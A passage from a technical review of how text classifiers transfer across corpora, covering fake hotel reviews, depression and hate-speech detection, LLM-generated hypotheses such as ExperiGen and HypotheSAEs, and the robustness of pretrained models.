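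Changing the training corpus sometimes helped as much as changing the features. BERT trained on TRT had an F-score of 0.15 on eRisk. Adding the questionnaire raised that to 0.41, while training plain BERT on RSDD instead, the largest of the depression corpora, gave 0.44. On RSDD, the questionnaire raised the TRT-trained score from 0.22 to 0.35, and training plain BERT on eRisk gave 0.36. eRisk has only 214 depressed users, compared with 6,805 in TRT, so the improvement can't come from a larger corpus and probably comes from a better choice of control users.

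For hate speech, the choice of training corpus mattered more than the choice between fine-tuning and the checklist. Two of the test sets, ETHOS and HateCheck, were the same for both corpora. On these, fine-tuned models averaged an AUC of 0.85 after training on HateXplain and 0.91 after training on Measuring Hate Speech. The checklist with HateXplain gave 0.84. Measuring Hate Speech is both larger and more varied than HateXplain, so size may explain part of the 0.06 gain.

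Variety in the training data doesn't help if the false cue is built into the labels. Hoy and Koulouri trained on pages from 168 publishers and limited the number from each. Classifiers using words and word vectors still lost an average of 28 points on the Facebook pages. Each publisher's articles all had the same label, so adding publishers would have given the classifiers more publishers to memorise.

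Some of the largest reported gains come from a different remedy, adding labelled examples from the target corpus. Ren and colleagues trained on their original English corpus together with half of the posts from a second corpus. This raised performance on the second corpus's three languages by 8.1 to 42.6 points and lowered it on the original by 3.2 to 4.1. When they instead continued training the original model on only a few hundred of the new posts, performance on the original corpus fell by four to nine times as much.

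Researchers can also generate varied examples. *PersonaHate* (2026) has language models write hate speech in the voices of many invented people, and reports that training on this text improves detection in most cases. A DeBERTa model trained on it had an F-score of 89.8% on a test set written by language models and 70.9% on HateXplain, which contains posts written by people. The difference may be partly because language models wrote both the training data and the first test set, though the two test sets also define hate differently.

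Conflicting definitions limit how much pooling corpora can help. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen human-labelled corpora in four languages by counting hate, offensiveness and abuse as one class. A rude post with no protected target is then labelled positive in one corpus and negative in another. No classifier can match both labels, even with more varied training texts or more abstract features.

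## Patterns described by language models, used as features

The depression questionnaire and the hate-speech checklist came from people who already knew what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of questions for fake reviews, but a language model might be able to write one by identifying what the words a classifier relies on have in common. Qu and colleagues tried this with the Chicago hotel reviews. They turned each proposed pattern into a phenomenon feature, which scores how closely a text fits a one-sentence description such as "deceptive reviews name the hotel and city".

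### From thirty words to nine patterns

To find the words, Qu and colleagues first trained logistic regression on TF-IDF-weighted word counts from the larger version of the Chicago corpus, which has 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews. They trained it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the reviews each time, and listed the 25 most predictive words for each label. Only 30 words were listed all ten times, 16 for genuine reviews and 14 for fake ones.

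They then gave the words to four language models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Nova Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), told them which label each group of words predicted, and asked what language patterns might lie behind them. The combined answers came to nine patterns:

| Words | Proposed pattern |
|---|---|
| location, street, river, Michigan | Genuine reviews give concrete locations and landmarks |
| rate, priceline | Genuine reviews discuss prices, booking sites or value |
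| reviews, helpful, us | Genuine reviews mention other reviews or a wish to be useful |
| small, large, quiet, bathroom, floor, breakfast | Genuine reviews describe specific, checkable features |
| luxury, luxurious | Fake reviews overstate luxury |
| hotel, Chicago, millennium | Fake reviews use generic terms and prominent place or brand names |
| seemed, recently, definitely | Fake reviews express certainty or are vague about time |
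| food, towels | Fake reviews list amenities without details |
| husband, vacation, staying, experience | Fake reviews use family roles and staged stories |

"Chicago" and "Michigan" (presumably Michigan Avenue) end up in patterns with opposite labels, which is an improvement on counting all proper nouns together. Other groupings seem less reliable. "Breakfast" counts as a specific feature and "food" as a vague amenity, but the language models were given the labels before they explained the words, and a fluent writer can find a reason for almost any list of words. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the patterns as hypotheses to be tested.

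### Turning a sentence into a number

To score a review, they put each pattern into an instruction that began "Write a hotel review that". They then had Gemma 7B, a small open-weight language model, compute how probable the actual review would be as a response:

P(review | pattern) = P(w₁ | pattern) × P(w₂ | pattern, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | pattern, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here the w's are the words of the review in order. A review that mentions luxury often should be more probable after an instruction to overstate luxury. Each review gets nine such scores, and logistic regression learns how to weight them.

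Most of this score has nothing to do with the pattern. Suppose Gemma gives each word a probability of about 1 in 20. The natural logarithm of the score is then about −300 for a review of 100 words and −389 for one of 130 words. If the instruction about place names raises the probability of "Chicago" from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, it adds only ln 4, or about 1.4, to the logarithm. Thirty extra words therefore change the logarithm more than sixty times as much as the pattern does.

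The nine scores share this unwanted part, so the classifier could cancel it by subtracting one score from another. But it could also use the shared part if that predicted the label. Uluslu and colleagues used a similar score to identify native languages, and avoided this problem by comparing only scores for the same essay, so length did not vary. Qu and colleagues describe no correction for length.

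### The test on three other cities

They trained three classifiers on all 1,600 Chicago reviews, one using words, one using patterns and one using both. They tested the classifiers on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them fake. F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, here for the fake reviews. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

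| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reviews flagged | Reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 83.6% | 59.6% | 0.696 | 171 | 355 |
| Nine patterns | 71.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% | 0.752 | 308 | 344 |
| Both | 77.9% | 86.0% | 66.7% | 0.751 | 186 | 374 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the patterns transfer better than the words. The patterns alone had a higher F1 than the words but slightly lower accuracy. The 11-review difference in accuracy is too small to mean much, because the two classifiers disagreed on at least 137, judging by how many fake and genuine reviews each one flagged.

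F1 is a poor guide here because a classifier can raise it by flagging many reviews. Calling all 480 reviews fake gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, only 0.03 below the word classifier's. Of the 480 reviews, 240 were fake. The word classifier flagged 171 and the pattern classifier flagged 308, so much of the difference in F1 may come from their different thresholds.

If we lowered the word classifier's threshold until it flagged 240 reviews, it would need to find 38 fakes among the 69 newly flagged reviews, or 55%, to beat the patterns' F1. This is quite possible, since fakes make up 31% of all the reviews it had left unflagged, and the 69 would be the ones it rated most likely to be fake. Its accuracy would then be 75.4%, also higher than the patterns'. A comparison of AUCs, which don't depend on the threshold, would show which features rank the reviews better,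 but Qu and colleagues don't report one.

The word classifier had low recall and high precision, as we would expect if "Chicago" was missing from the new reviews and most of the other words were still predictive.

The combined classifier is the better evidence for the patterns. It beat words alone on all four measures and classified 19 more reviews correctly. Whether chance could explain those 19 reviews depends on how often the two classifiers differed. McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same texts by computing

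(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of texts that only the first classifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here b − c is 19, so the result is significant only if b + c is below about 94, or a fifth of the test set. That is plausible, since both classifiers had the same words to work with, but the published figures don't settle it.

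The word-based baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. Before training, Qu and colleagues removed stop words, which are very common words that carry little meaning on their own. Standard lists of these include "I" and "my", and Li and colleagues had found "I" more typical of fake reviews for both hotels and doctors. Li and colleagues' classifier, trained on single words from Chicago reviews, was 79.9% accurate on New York hotels. Even the combined classifier reached only 77.9%, although the test sets and classifiers differ.

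### Did the patterns matter?

If the nine scores do improve transfer, the content of the patterns may not be the reason. Length is another possible explanation, though probably a weak one in the Chicago corpus, where Ott and colleagues matched the lengths of the positive reviews. General style could also explain the improvement, because people inventing a hotel stay may write more predictable sentences than real guests do. A language model would then give their reviews a higher probability after almost any instruction.

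Gemma's training data may also have included some of the reviews. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using such models, argues that whether the quality of their hypotheses generalises can be judged only if the test material did not leak into their training. The genuine Chicago reviews appeared on public travel and review sites, while the fakes existed only in a research corpus. A model trained on web pages could therefore have had more exposure to the genuine reviews, which could help it tell them from the fakes, and the same difference in origin could help it in the other cities. The training data of the language models that proposed the patterns may also have included earlier papers about "Chicago" and fake reviews.

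A simple control would test these explanations by replacing the nine patterns with irrelevant ones, such as "mentions the weather", or by using only "Write a hotel review" with no pattern. If those scores improved the word classifier as much, the improvement would not depend on what the patterns describe. Qu and colleagues report no such control.

The nine patterns were also tested only as a group, so the result doesn't show whether naming the city is a transferable cue. The finding that city names predict fakes in the three other cities is more direct evidence for that pattern than the nine scores are. A short program could test the pattern without Gemma by checking whether each review names its hotel's own city. A classifier using that feature could be trained on Chicago reviews and applied to Houston reviews, with no need to decide how "generic terms" and "brand names" affect the same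 score.

### Patterns in a prompt

Qu and colleagues also gave the patterns directly to the four language models and asked them to classify the Chicago reviews. Without the patterns, the models were 55% to 67% accurate. With them, accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points, to between 60% and 70%:

| Language model | Accuracy without patterns | Accuracy with patterns | Recall without patterns | Recall with patterns |
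|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 48.4% | 58.4% |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 59.6% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 66.0% | 36.3% | 42.4% |

Qu and colleagues describe the results without patterns as no better than guessing, based on an average F1 of 0.476. But most of the models had better-than-chance accuracy. Their F1 was low because they labeled most of the fakes as genuine, as the students in the original study did. With the patterns, all four models labeled more texts as fake, which accounts for part of the gain.

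This test used the same reviews that had supplied the 30 words, so it can't show transfer, but it does include something close to the missing control. Haiku's accuracy was 66.9% with no patterns. It fell to 59.9% with patterns Haiku proposed from its general knowledge, and to 62.7% with patterns based on a sample of 60 reviews. Plausible descriptions can evidently make a classifier worse, and the word list kept the model closer to what distinguished these particular reviews.

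A word-counting classifier still did much better within the Chicago corpus, with an average F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.658 for the best language model even with the patterns. The language models were inexpensive ones from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

### Showing patterns to people

The patterns may be more useful to people, who can't apply thousands of word weights in their heads. In earlier work on the same problem, Lai and Tan (2019) studied how explanations and predictions affect people's judgments of deceptive reviews. Qu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that highlighting influential words can improve decisions, but argue that people also need to know why the words matter.

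In an online study with 220 participants, people who saw the patterns were significantly better at detecting fakes without a classifier's help than people who saw only the predictive words. This is probably the clearest practical benefit of writing the cues as sentences.

In a smaller study of how people used the patterns, eight participants judged four genuine and four fake Chicago reviews while seeing a classifier's predictions, first with influential words highlighted and then with a pattern attached to each word. The words alone confused all eight, and several made up reasons for them. With the patterns, they reasoned about broader habits of writing, and seven accepted some explanations while rejecting others. One agreed that extreme superlatives were suspicious but disagreed with other patterns.

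Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Literature Meets Data*, also found that generated hypotheses improved people's accuracy, by 7.44% and 14.19% on two tasks. Their method combines patterns found in labelled data with findings from published research, because patterns drawn from data alone risk overfitting and published findings may not fit the data at hand.

Helping a person judge reviews is a different test from helping a classifier transfer, because a person can notice that a sentence about Chicago doesn't apply in Houston, or reject a pattern that sounds wrong. The eight-person study used only Chicago reviews, so it can't show how well people would do this in a new city.

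### Finding patterns directly in labelled texts

Other methods look for patterns in the texts themselves, without a list of words. *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HypoGeniC, which gives a language model a few labelled examples and asks for hypotheses about what separates the classes. It then uses the hypotheses to classify more examples, updates each hypothesis's score based on how well it does, and proposes new hypotheses from the examples it got wrong. The scoring rule balances using the best hypotheses so far with trying those that have been tested less.

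Zhou and colleagues report that this method beat supervised learning by 12.1% and 11.6% on two difficult real-world datasets, but their experiments used only about 200 training examples. Word-based classifiers improve a lot with more data, as the native-language studies showed, so a comparison with so few examples favours a method that starts with a language model's knowledge.

HypotheSAEs, the method Movva, Peng and colleagues present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, is designed for larger corpora. It first converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that must reconstruct each embedding from only a few active features. For a corpus of US Congress speeches, the network could use 32 of 4,096 features for each passage. This restriction tends to produce features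 that correspond to recognisable topics or habits.

The second step uses lasso regression to select features that predict the label. Lasso penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. In the third step, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a selected feature is strongly active and ten in which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and a smaller model checks which description best separates a further 200 texts.

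Movva and colleagues prove that a good description of a predictive feature must also be predictive. They measure a feature by its separation score S, the difference between the average label when the feature is present and when it is absent. For a feature Z and its description D, the result is

|S(D) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(D absent), P(Z absent))

where recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of speeches, and Republicans gave 75% of those speeches but only 49% of the rest. Its separation score is 0.26. If the description has a recall and precision of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the description's own score is at least 0.15.

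That guarantee applies only to the corpus used to measure recall, precision and separation. It doesn't limit S in another corpus, where the same accurate description could have a score of zero or indicate the other party.

The descriptions capture information that a short phrase list misses. Movva and colleagues took 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to Republicans or Democrats and used their counts to predict speakers' parties. The AUC was 0.61, and adding 33 significant descriptions raised it to 0.74. For example, the phrase "oil companies" doesn't show whether a speaker is praising or attacking them, while "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices" does. But the baseline classifier used only those 300 phrases rather than every word in the corpus, and the test speeches came from the same Congress as the training speeches.

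Some descriptions transfer simply because they nearly restate the label. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's patterns predicted star ratings slightly better than those of HypotheSAEs, but one of its best patterns was disappointment with the overall dining experience. That is nearly the definition of a low rating, so it should work in any city. Fake hotel reviews have no equivalent pattern, because nothing in their text comes close to stating that the reviewer never stayed at the hotel.

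Descriptions like these can also serve as the only inputs to a classifier, which makes it a concept bottleneck model. Movva and colleagues mention a version in which a language model proposes the concepts from a description of the task. The nine depression symptoms were used in much the same way, although experts chose them. Training on explanations constrains the model less, because it sees the whole text and learns to give a reason as well as a label. It could learn to give a sound reason while still using a shortcut to choose the label.

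### Testing a pattern before keeping it

Both HypoGeniC and HypotheSAEs keep patterns that predict the label. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) argue that this accepts too many false cues. Their system, ExperiGen, looks for other explanations for each pattern before accepting it.

ExperiGen has two language-model agents. The Generator proposes a hypothesis, such as "longer counterarguments are more persuasive". The Experimenter decides how to measure it, writes and runs code for the statistical tests, and asks a language model to label features that code can't easily detect. If longer arguments also contain more citations, the Generator can propose a second test that holds citations constant. The agents repeat this process several times. Each extra test is another chance for a result to look significant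 by luck, so the system divides the significance threshold by the number of steps. With four steps, a 5% threshold becomes 1.25%.

Sengupta and colleagues compared the methods on tasks from HypoBench, a benchmark for generated hypotheses that Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, introduced. Its tasks come with test sets from familiar and unfamiliar sources. These are the accuracies on fake hotel reviews, with the language model that made the final predictions in the column headings:

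| Method | Familiar, GPT-4o | Unfamiliar, GPT-4o | Familiar, Qwen3 32B | Unfamiliar, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExperiGen | 78.0% | 85.2% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| HypoGeniC | 76.0% | 77.7% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| HypotheSAEs | 62.9% | 60.6% | 52.4% | 61.2% |
| Prompt without examples | 65.0% | 69.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Prompt with three examples | 64.8% | 75.8% | 62.0% | 70.8% |

ExperiGen has the highest score in every column. But in nine of the ten pairs of scores, the score is higher on the unfamiliar reviews than on the familiar ones, whereas a classifier that has learned shortcuts usually scores lower on unfamiliar text. Prompting without examples, which uses nothing from the training corpus, also scored higher on the unfamiliar reviews, so they are probably easier. A higher score on them therefore isn't evidence that a method resists distribution shift.

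The comparison has no unigram classifier, so it can't show that patterns transfer better than words. Qu and colleagues' word classifier was 74.0% accurate on hotels in three other cities. If the two test sets are similar, plain word counts would score well above HypotheSAEs and below HypoGeniC and ExperiGen. HypotheSAEs may also have scored low because its autoencoder needs many texts to learn from, and the HypoBench tasks have fewer than 1,000 examples.

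ExperiGen's 85.2% also seems to conflict with another result from Sengupta and colleagues. In a separate comparison of language models in the Generator role, they report 71.0% for what appears to be the same set-up on the same task. At 71.0%, ExperiGen would score below both HypoGeniC and prompting with three examples. The strongest Generator in that comparison, o3, reached only 73.1%. Sengupta and colleagues don't explain the gap between 85.2% and 71.0%, so it is hard to know how large ExperiGen's advantage is.

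In the ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, the full system was 85.1% accurate on the unfamiliar fake reviews, close to the higher figure. Accuracy fell to 72.4% when the system kept its first proposals without refining them, and to 80.3% when it accepted hypotheses for their accuracy instead of testing them statistically. If these figures hold, most of the benefit comes from revising a pattern after seeing how it fails.

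ExperiGen found that genuine reviews contained more exact prices and other numbers, while fake ones had more intensifiers and more extreme sentiment. Earlier studies had already found numbers and exaggerated sentiment to be among the more consistent cues in reviews. Another of ExperiGen's hypotheses was that fake reviews rarely tie a service to an exact date or time, which would fit the idea that their writers have no memory of a stay.

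Labeling texts for such patterns introduces errors that counting words does not, even when the words are bad cues. On 1,000 online posts, GPT-4o's labels for features such as metaphor and sentiment had an average F1 of 0.79 against expert judgments. When Sengupta and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels that ExperiGen used, accuracy on the unfamiliar reviews fell by 2.7 points. It fell by 5.5 points when they flipped 20%.

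### "I ask unanimous consent"

The clearest example of a stated pattern that fails to transfer comes from the US Congress. Movva and colleagues applied HypotheSAEs to speeches from 2005 to 2007 and found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker. Passages with the phrase were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican than passages without it. The pattern remained significant on held-out speeches after a correction for testing many patterns at once.

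A member of Congress uses the phrase to ask to skip a formal step, for example to let a committee meet while the chamber is sitting. The request succeeds if nobody objects. Nothing about the phrase is conservative. Sengupta and colleagues describe the six steps ExperiGen took to reach this conclusion.

ExperiGen's first test found the same association with Republicans. The second found that the phrase was concentrated among members who manage routine business. Because the majority party controls the agenda, the third test compared majority and minority speakers, and found that the majority used the phrase about 3.2 times as often. The fourth found that about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, which explains why this looked like a party difference.

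In the fifth test, ExperiGen put party and majority status into one model. Majority status kept a coefficient of 0.28, while the coefficient for being a Republican fell to 0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. Finally, ExperiGen tested speeches from the 103rd Congress (1993–95), when Democrats had the majority. Democrats used the phrase more often in these speeches, reversing the association, and ExperiGen rejected the pattern.

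An ordinary held-out test would probably have missed this. Suppose that both parties give equally many speeches and the majority uses the phrase 3.2 times as often as the minority. The majority then gives 3.2/4.2, or 76%, of the speeches that contain it. A rule that labels those speeches Republican is right 76% of the time under a Republican majority and 24% of the time under a Democratic one. If 95% of the speeches in a random sample come from Republican-majority sessions, the rule is still right about 73% of the time.

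The original study by Movva and colleagues used speeches from a single two-year Congress in which Republicans held both chambers, so being a Republican and belonging to the majority were practically the same thing in their data. Sengupta and colleagues criticize HypotheSAEs for not including further questions, but neither further questions nor more speeches from those two years could have separated the two.

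Sengupta and colleagues describe the corpus for ExperiGen's test once as speeches from 2005 to 2007 and once as 140,000 speeches from six Congresses, but the test makes sense only with the longer period. They also report 0.30 as a regression coefficient and 53% as an accuracy for the first step, while Movva and colleagues report the same two numbers as a separation score and an AUC. The reversal doesn't depend on which is right, and it fits how Congress works, so the conclusion is convincing even if the exact coefficients are not.

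Other patterns on the HypotheSAEs list may also depend on which party is in power. HypotheSAEs linked talk about scheduling votes to Republicans and criticism of government policies to Democrats, who were then in opposition. ExperiGen found that talk about government accountability was a stronger sign of party when the opposing party was in power. A description like "criticizes government policies or actions" is broad, readable and accurate, but it could become a sign of the other party after an election.

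*Position* (2025), an argument for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, points out that a hypothesis in words can be tested later, so it can still be useful even if the underlying features contain errors. The Congress example supports this, since it is much easier to think of a test for "I ask unanimous consent" than for feature 2,051 of an autoencoder. But the test has to use data in which the suspected explanation varies.

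### Choosing what to hold constant

A researcher who already suspects a false cue can design the search to account for it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to look for differences within groups that the researcher defines. It borrows an example from earlier work on Congress, where talk about national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. As with "Chicago", the cue comes from geography and has little to do with the researcher's question.

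One of their methods subtracts each group's average from both the features and the labels before selecting features. Suppose that Republicans give 55% of procedural speeches and 50% of policy speeches. The subtraction removes this 5-point difference, so a feature that only marks a speech as procedural no longer helps predict the speaker's party. The method also gives small groups more weight so that a large group doesn't dominate the selection. The second method lets a feature's weight vary by group, so the same feature can predict opposite labels in different groups.

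To test the methods, Xu and colleagues planted known differences in collections of bill summaries and scored how closely the generated patterns matched them, from 0 to 1. When the relevant topics were rare, ordinary selection scored 0.39 and the first method 0.73. When the differences reversed between two periods, ordinary selection scored 0.48, the first method 0.45 and the second 0.60. Simply telling a language model which group each text belonged to did not help consistently.

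The two methods would probably treat "I ask unanimous consent" differently if the data included Congresses controlled by each party. With equal weight on each kind of majority, the phrase's opposite associations would largely cancel, and the first method would drop it. The second would keep it as a pattern whose meaning depends on which party has the majority. That is useful to a political scientist, but a classifier could use the pattern on a new Congress only if it were given the majority party as an input.

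Xu and colleagues separated policy discussion from procedural talk in real speeches and had two experts rate the patterns that only one of the two methods had found. The adjusted method's patterns scored 3.25 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.75 for ordinary selection. The experts rated only two patterns from each method, and procedural talk remained prominent in both methods' results. The study measured how useful the patterns were to researchers and did not test whether they predicted a speaker's party in another Congress.

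These methods also can't adjust for something that never varies. Xu and colleagues used speeches from the same two years as the original HypotheSAEs study, so they couldn't have separated party from majority status. Similarly, crowd workers wrote the fake hotel reviews about all four cities, so the methods can't separate signs of deception from signs of crowd workers' writing.

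## Representations learned by neural networks

A phenomenon feature exists only after a person or a language model has described the pattern in words. A neural network trained on large amounts of text might group words usefully without anyone naming the groups. If so, a classifier could learn something about "Houston" from reviews that mention only "Chicago".

Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, and adjust these lists so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Chicago" and "Houston" both follow "flight to" and "downtown", so their embeddings end up close together. BERT and later models compute a new embedding for each word in every sentence. They are first trained to predict missing or upcoming words, which is called pretraining, and can then be fine-tuned on a set of labelled texts.

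A linear classifier that uses embeddings has a weight for each number in the list, not for each word. Suppose, with invented values, that "Chicago" is (0.96, 0.28) and "Houston" is (0.96, −0.28), where the first number reflects being a city. Each fake review containing "Chicago" moves the weights in the direction of that word's list. If no other word moves them, "Houston" gets a share of the same evidence equal to

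0.96 × 0.96 − 0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 0.84

If "Chicago" counts 0.69 toward "fake", as in the earlier naive Bayes example, "Houston" counts 0.58 even though it never appeared in training. A unigram classifier would give it no weight.

Like the feature "names the city where the hotel stands", the embeddings help only if the habit carries over to Houston. If the habit reverses elsewhere, or came only from the crowd workers' instructions, the embeddings spread a false cue to every city. Like plain masking, they also don't distinguish the hotel's own city from one that a guest mentions for comparison. BERT could distinguish these uses, since its lists of numbers depend on the sentence, but only if doing so helped it predict the training labels. Even with pretraining, GPT-2 still used actors' names to predict whether a review was good or bad.

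### How far evidence should spread

Embeddings show which words are neighbours, but not how many of those neighbours should share a label. Mahabal, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) used the training labels to decide how many in *Text Classification with Few Examples using Controlled Generalization*. For example, "wheat" can indicate a news category for agriculture or one for grains. "Barley" is then good evidence for either category, but "peaches" is good evidence only for agriculture.

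Their features come from a table that links words and phrases to more than a million contexts. Anyone can read the list of words behind a feature, which makes the method easier to inspect than BERT. One feature is "occurs near Saturn V", the name of a rocket. In a sample of 320 newsgroup messages, only 18 came from the group about space. Words strongly linked to the feature, such as "rocket" and "apollo", occurred nine times in those 18 messages and twice in the others. The feature's precision was therefore 9/11, or 82%, compared with a base rate of 6%. The method scores a feature by

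(precision − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

which gives 0.81 here, before a correction for small counts.

The feature also covers "space shuttle", "space station", "launch pad" and "payload", none of which occurred in the 320 messages. In the test messages, these four terms appeared 14 times in the space group and three times elsewhere. A cut-off excludes weakly linked words such as "kennedy" and "capacity", which appeared once in the space group and eight times elsewhere.

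The method keeps a feature only if at least two different words from the class support it. If "chicago" were the only city in the fake reviews, a feature for city names would fail this test, and the method would not extend the cue to other cities. But the feature would pass if a few fake reviews mentioned other cities. A feature that linked "chicago" with "millennium" would also pass, although it would be useless for reviews from Houston.

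With 320 training examples, a small network using these features had a higher F-score than a neural network using ordinary embeddings on three of four tasks. On the newsgroups task, it scored 61.7 and the other network scored 43.9. With all the training data, BERT scored 4 to 9 points higher than the small network on all four tasks. Mahabal and colleagues showed that evidence can carry over to unseen words, but they tested this only on texts from the same corpus as the training examples.

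### Pretrained models on new texts

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared models based on word counts, older neural models and pretrained ones on seven datasets. In one test, the researchers trained the models on short film reviews by experts (SST-2) and tested them on long ones by the public (IMDb), then did the reverse.

| Model | SST-2 to SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDb | IMDb to IMDb | IMDb to SST-2 |
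|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.6% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| Average of word2vec embeddings | 81.4% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate on the new reviews and also lost less accuracy. Putting similar words close together was not enough by itself, since word counts did better than both word2vec models in the last column. GloVe embeddings did better in the same test, so the result depends partly on which embeddings a model uses.

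The amount of pretraining text doesn't fully explain BERT's advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion. Larger versions of BERT lost no less accuracy than smaller ones, while RoBERTa, which learned from more text than BERT, was more robust.

RoBERTa had a smaller advantage over word counts when the words learned in training still predicted the label. When models were trained on restaurant reviews for one cuisine and tested on reviews for another, the word-count model lost an average of 2.5 points over the twelve pairings and RoBERTa lost 0.9.

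One rule for sentiment probably works in both corpora, as with Ben-David and colleagues' product reviews. Panda and Levitan's deception corpora had no such shared rule, and BERT did little better than guessing when trained on one and tested on another. Pretraining can help a classifier find a relation that corpora share, but only if there is one.

Later results are also less favourable to fine-tuned models. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found pretrained ones less robust than traditional ones when the data were noisy. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) tested classifiers that sort educational questions by the kind of thinking they require. On unseen datasets, F-scores fell by an average of 0.25 for a word-based SVM and 0.28 for BERT.

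*Baszta* (2026) compares a pretrained model with TF-IDF features (words, word pairs and character sequences) on unsafe Polish text. When every category counted equally, the pretrained model led by 4.3 points in-domain and 3.4 points on an outside test set. When every decision counted equally, its lead grew from 7.6 points in-domain to 13.6 points on the outside set. The paper describes the pretrained model as more robust to new domains, but only the second measure supports this.

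Pretrained classifiers can also fail by misplacing the threshold, as the SVM did with doctor reviews. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a multilingual model with an F-score of 0.929 on the Urdu news corpus it was trained on and 0.005 on another. It labeled 99.7% of the second corpus's articles fake, although half were real. Its accuracy was therefore about 50%, and the F-score doesn't show whether it still ranked real articles above fake ones. Training on the second corpus and testing on the first gave an F-score of 0.771.

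A classifier that could detect unfamiliar text could at least abstain from labelling it. Hendrycks and colleagues set each sentiment model's confidence threshold so that it would flag 95% of texts from unrelated corpora. At that setting, the word-count model also flagged 88% of ordinary film reviews on average, compared with 31% for BERT Large and the 95% expected from random guessing. However, in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled most human writing from unseen domains as machine-written, and it made 99.4% of its predictions on those domains with at least 95% confidence.

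### Classifying without a training corpus

A current language model can often do the task from a description, without fine-tuning, as GPT-4 did with the exam essays. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten social-media datasets in five languages, with four emotion labels. The three best systems without fine-tuning were GPT-6 Luna and two "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer.

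These systems scored about one F-score point below a pretrained model fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test, and 8 to 15 points above models fine-tuned on a different one. Fine-tuned models therefore lost roughly 9 to 16 points when tested on a different dataset. One explanation, from earlier work that Piccolo and colleagues cite, is that fine-tuning on one dataset can distort the features learned in pretraining.

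This is the strongest recent evidence that learned representations can perform abstraction, but it is uneven. The test sets cannot rule out an average advantage of 4 to 5 points for in-domain fine-tuning, and on individual datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. The study had no word-counting baseline, and its datasets are public, so some of the texts may have been in the language models' training data.

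Emotion classification also suits this approach because the label names indicate what to look for in a text. The label "fake" indicates much less about the wording of a hotel review. Without help, the older, cheaper language models that Qu and colleagues tried on the Chicago reviews did only modestly better than guessing.

### Modelling the whole text

A classifier's training objective also affects how much it depends on one strong cue. An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier, such as naive Bayes, learns the probability of the text given each label and then applies Bayes' rule. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a small language model as a generative classifier. They put a marker for the label at the start of each training text and trained the model to predict every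 word that followed. To classify a new text, the model tries each label and adds up the log probabilities of the words, as in the token-probability method for native languages. It then adds log p(label) to account for how common the label is.

A discriminative classifier can stop learning from most texts once a shortcut labels them confidently, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's network did. A generative classifier still has to predict all the other words, so its training rewards learning weaker cues that a discriminative classifier may never need. Suppose "Chicago" adds 0.69 to the log-odds that a review is fake, while twenty other words in the review are each 10% more common in truthful reviews. If the words are treated as independent, those twenty together contribute 20 × ln 1.1, or 1.91, toward "truthful", outweighing "Chicago".

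The false cue remains because "Chicago" really is more common in the fake reviews. With unlimited data and perfect models, both methods would give the same probabilities, so any advantage comes from what they learn from limited data.

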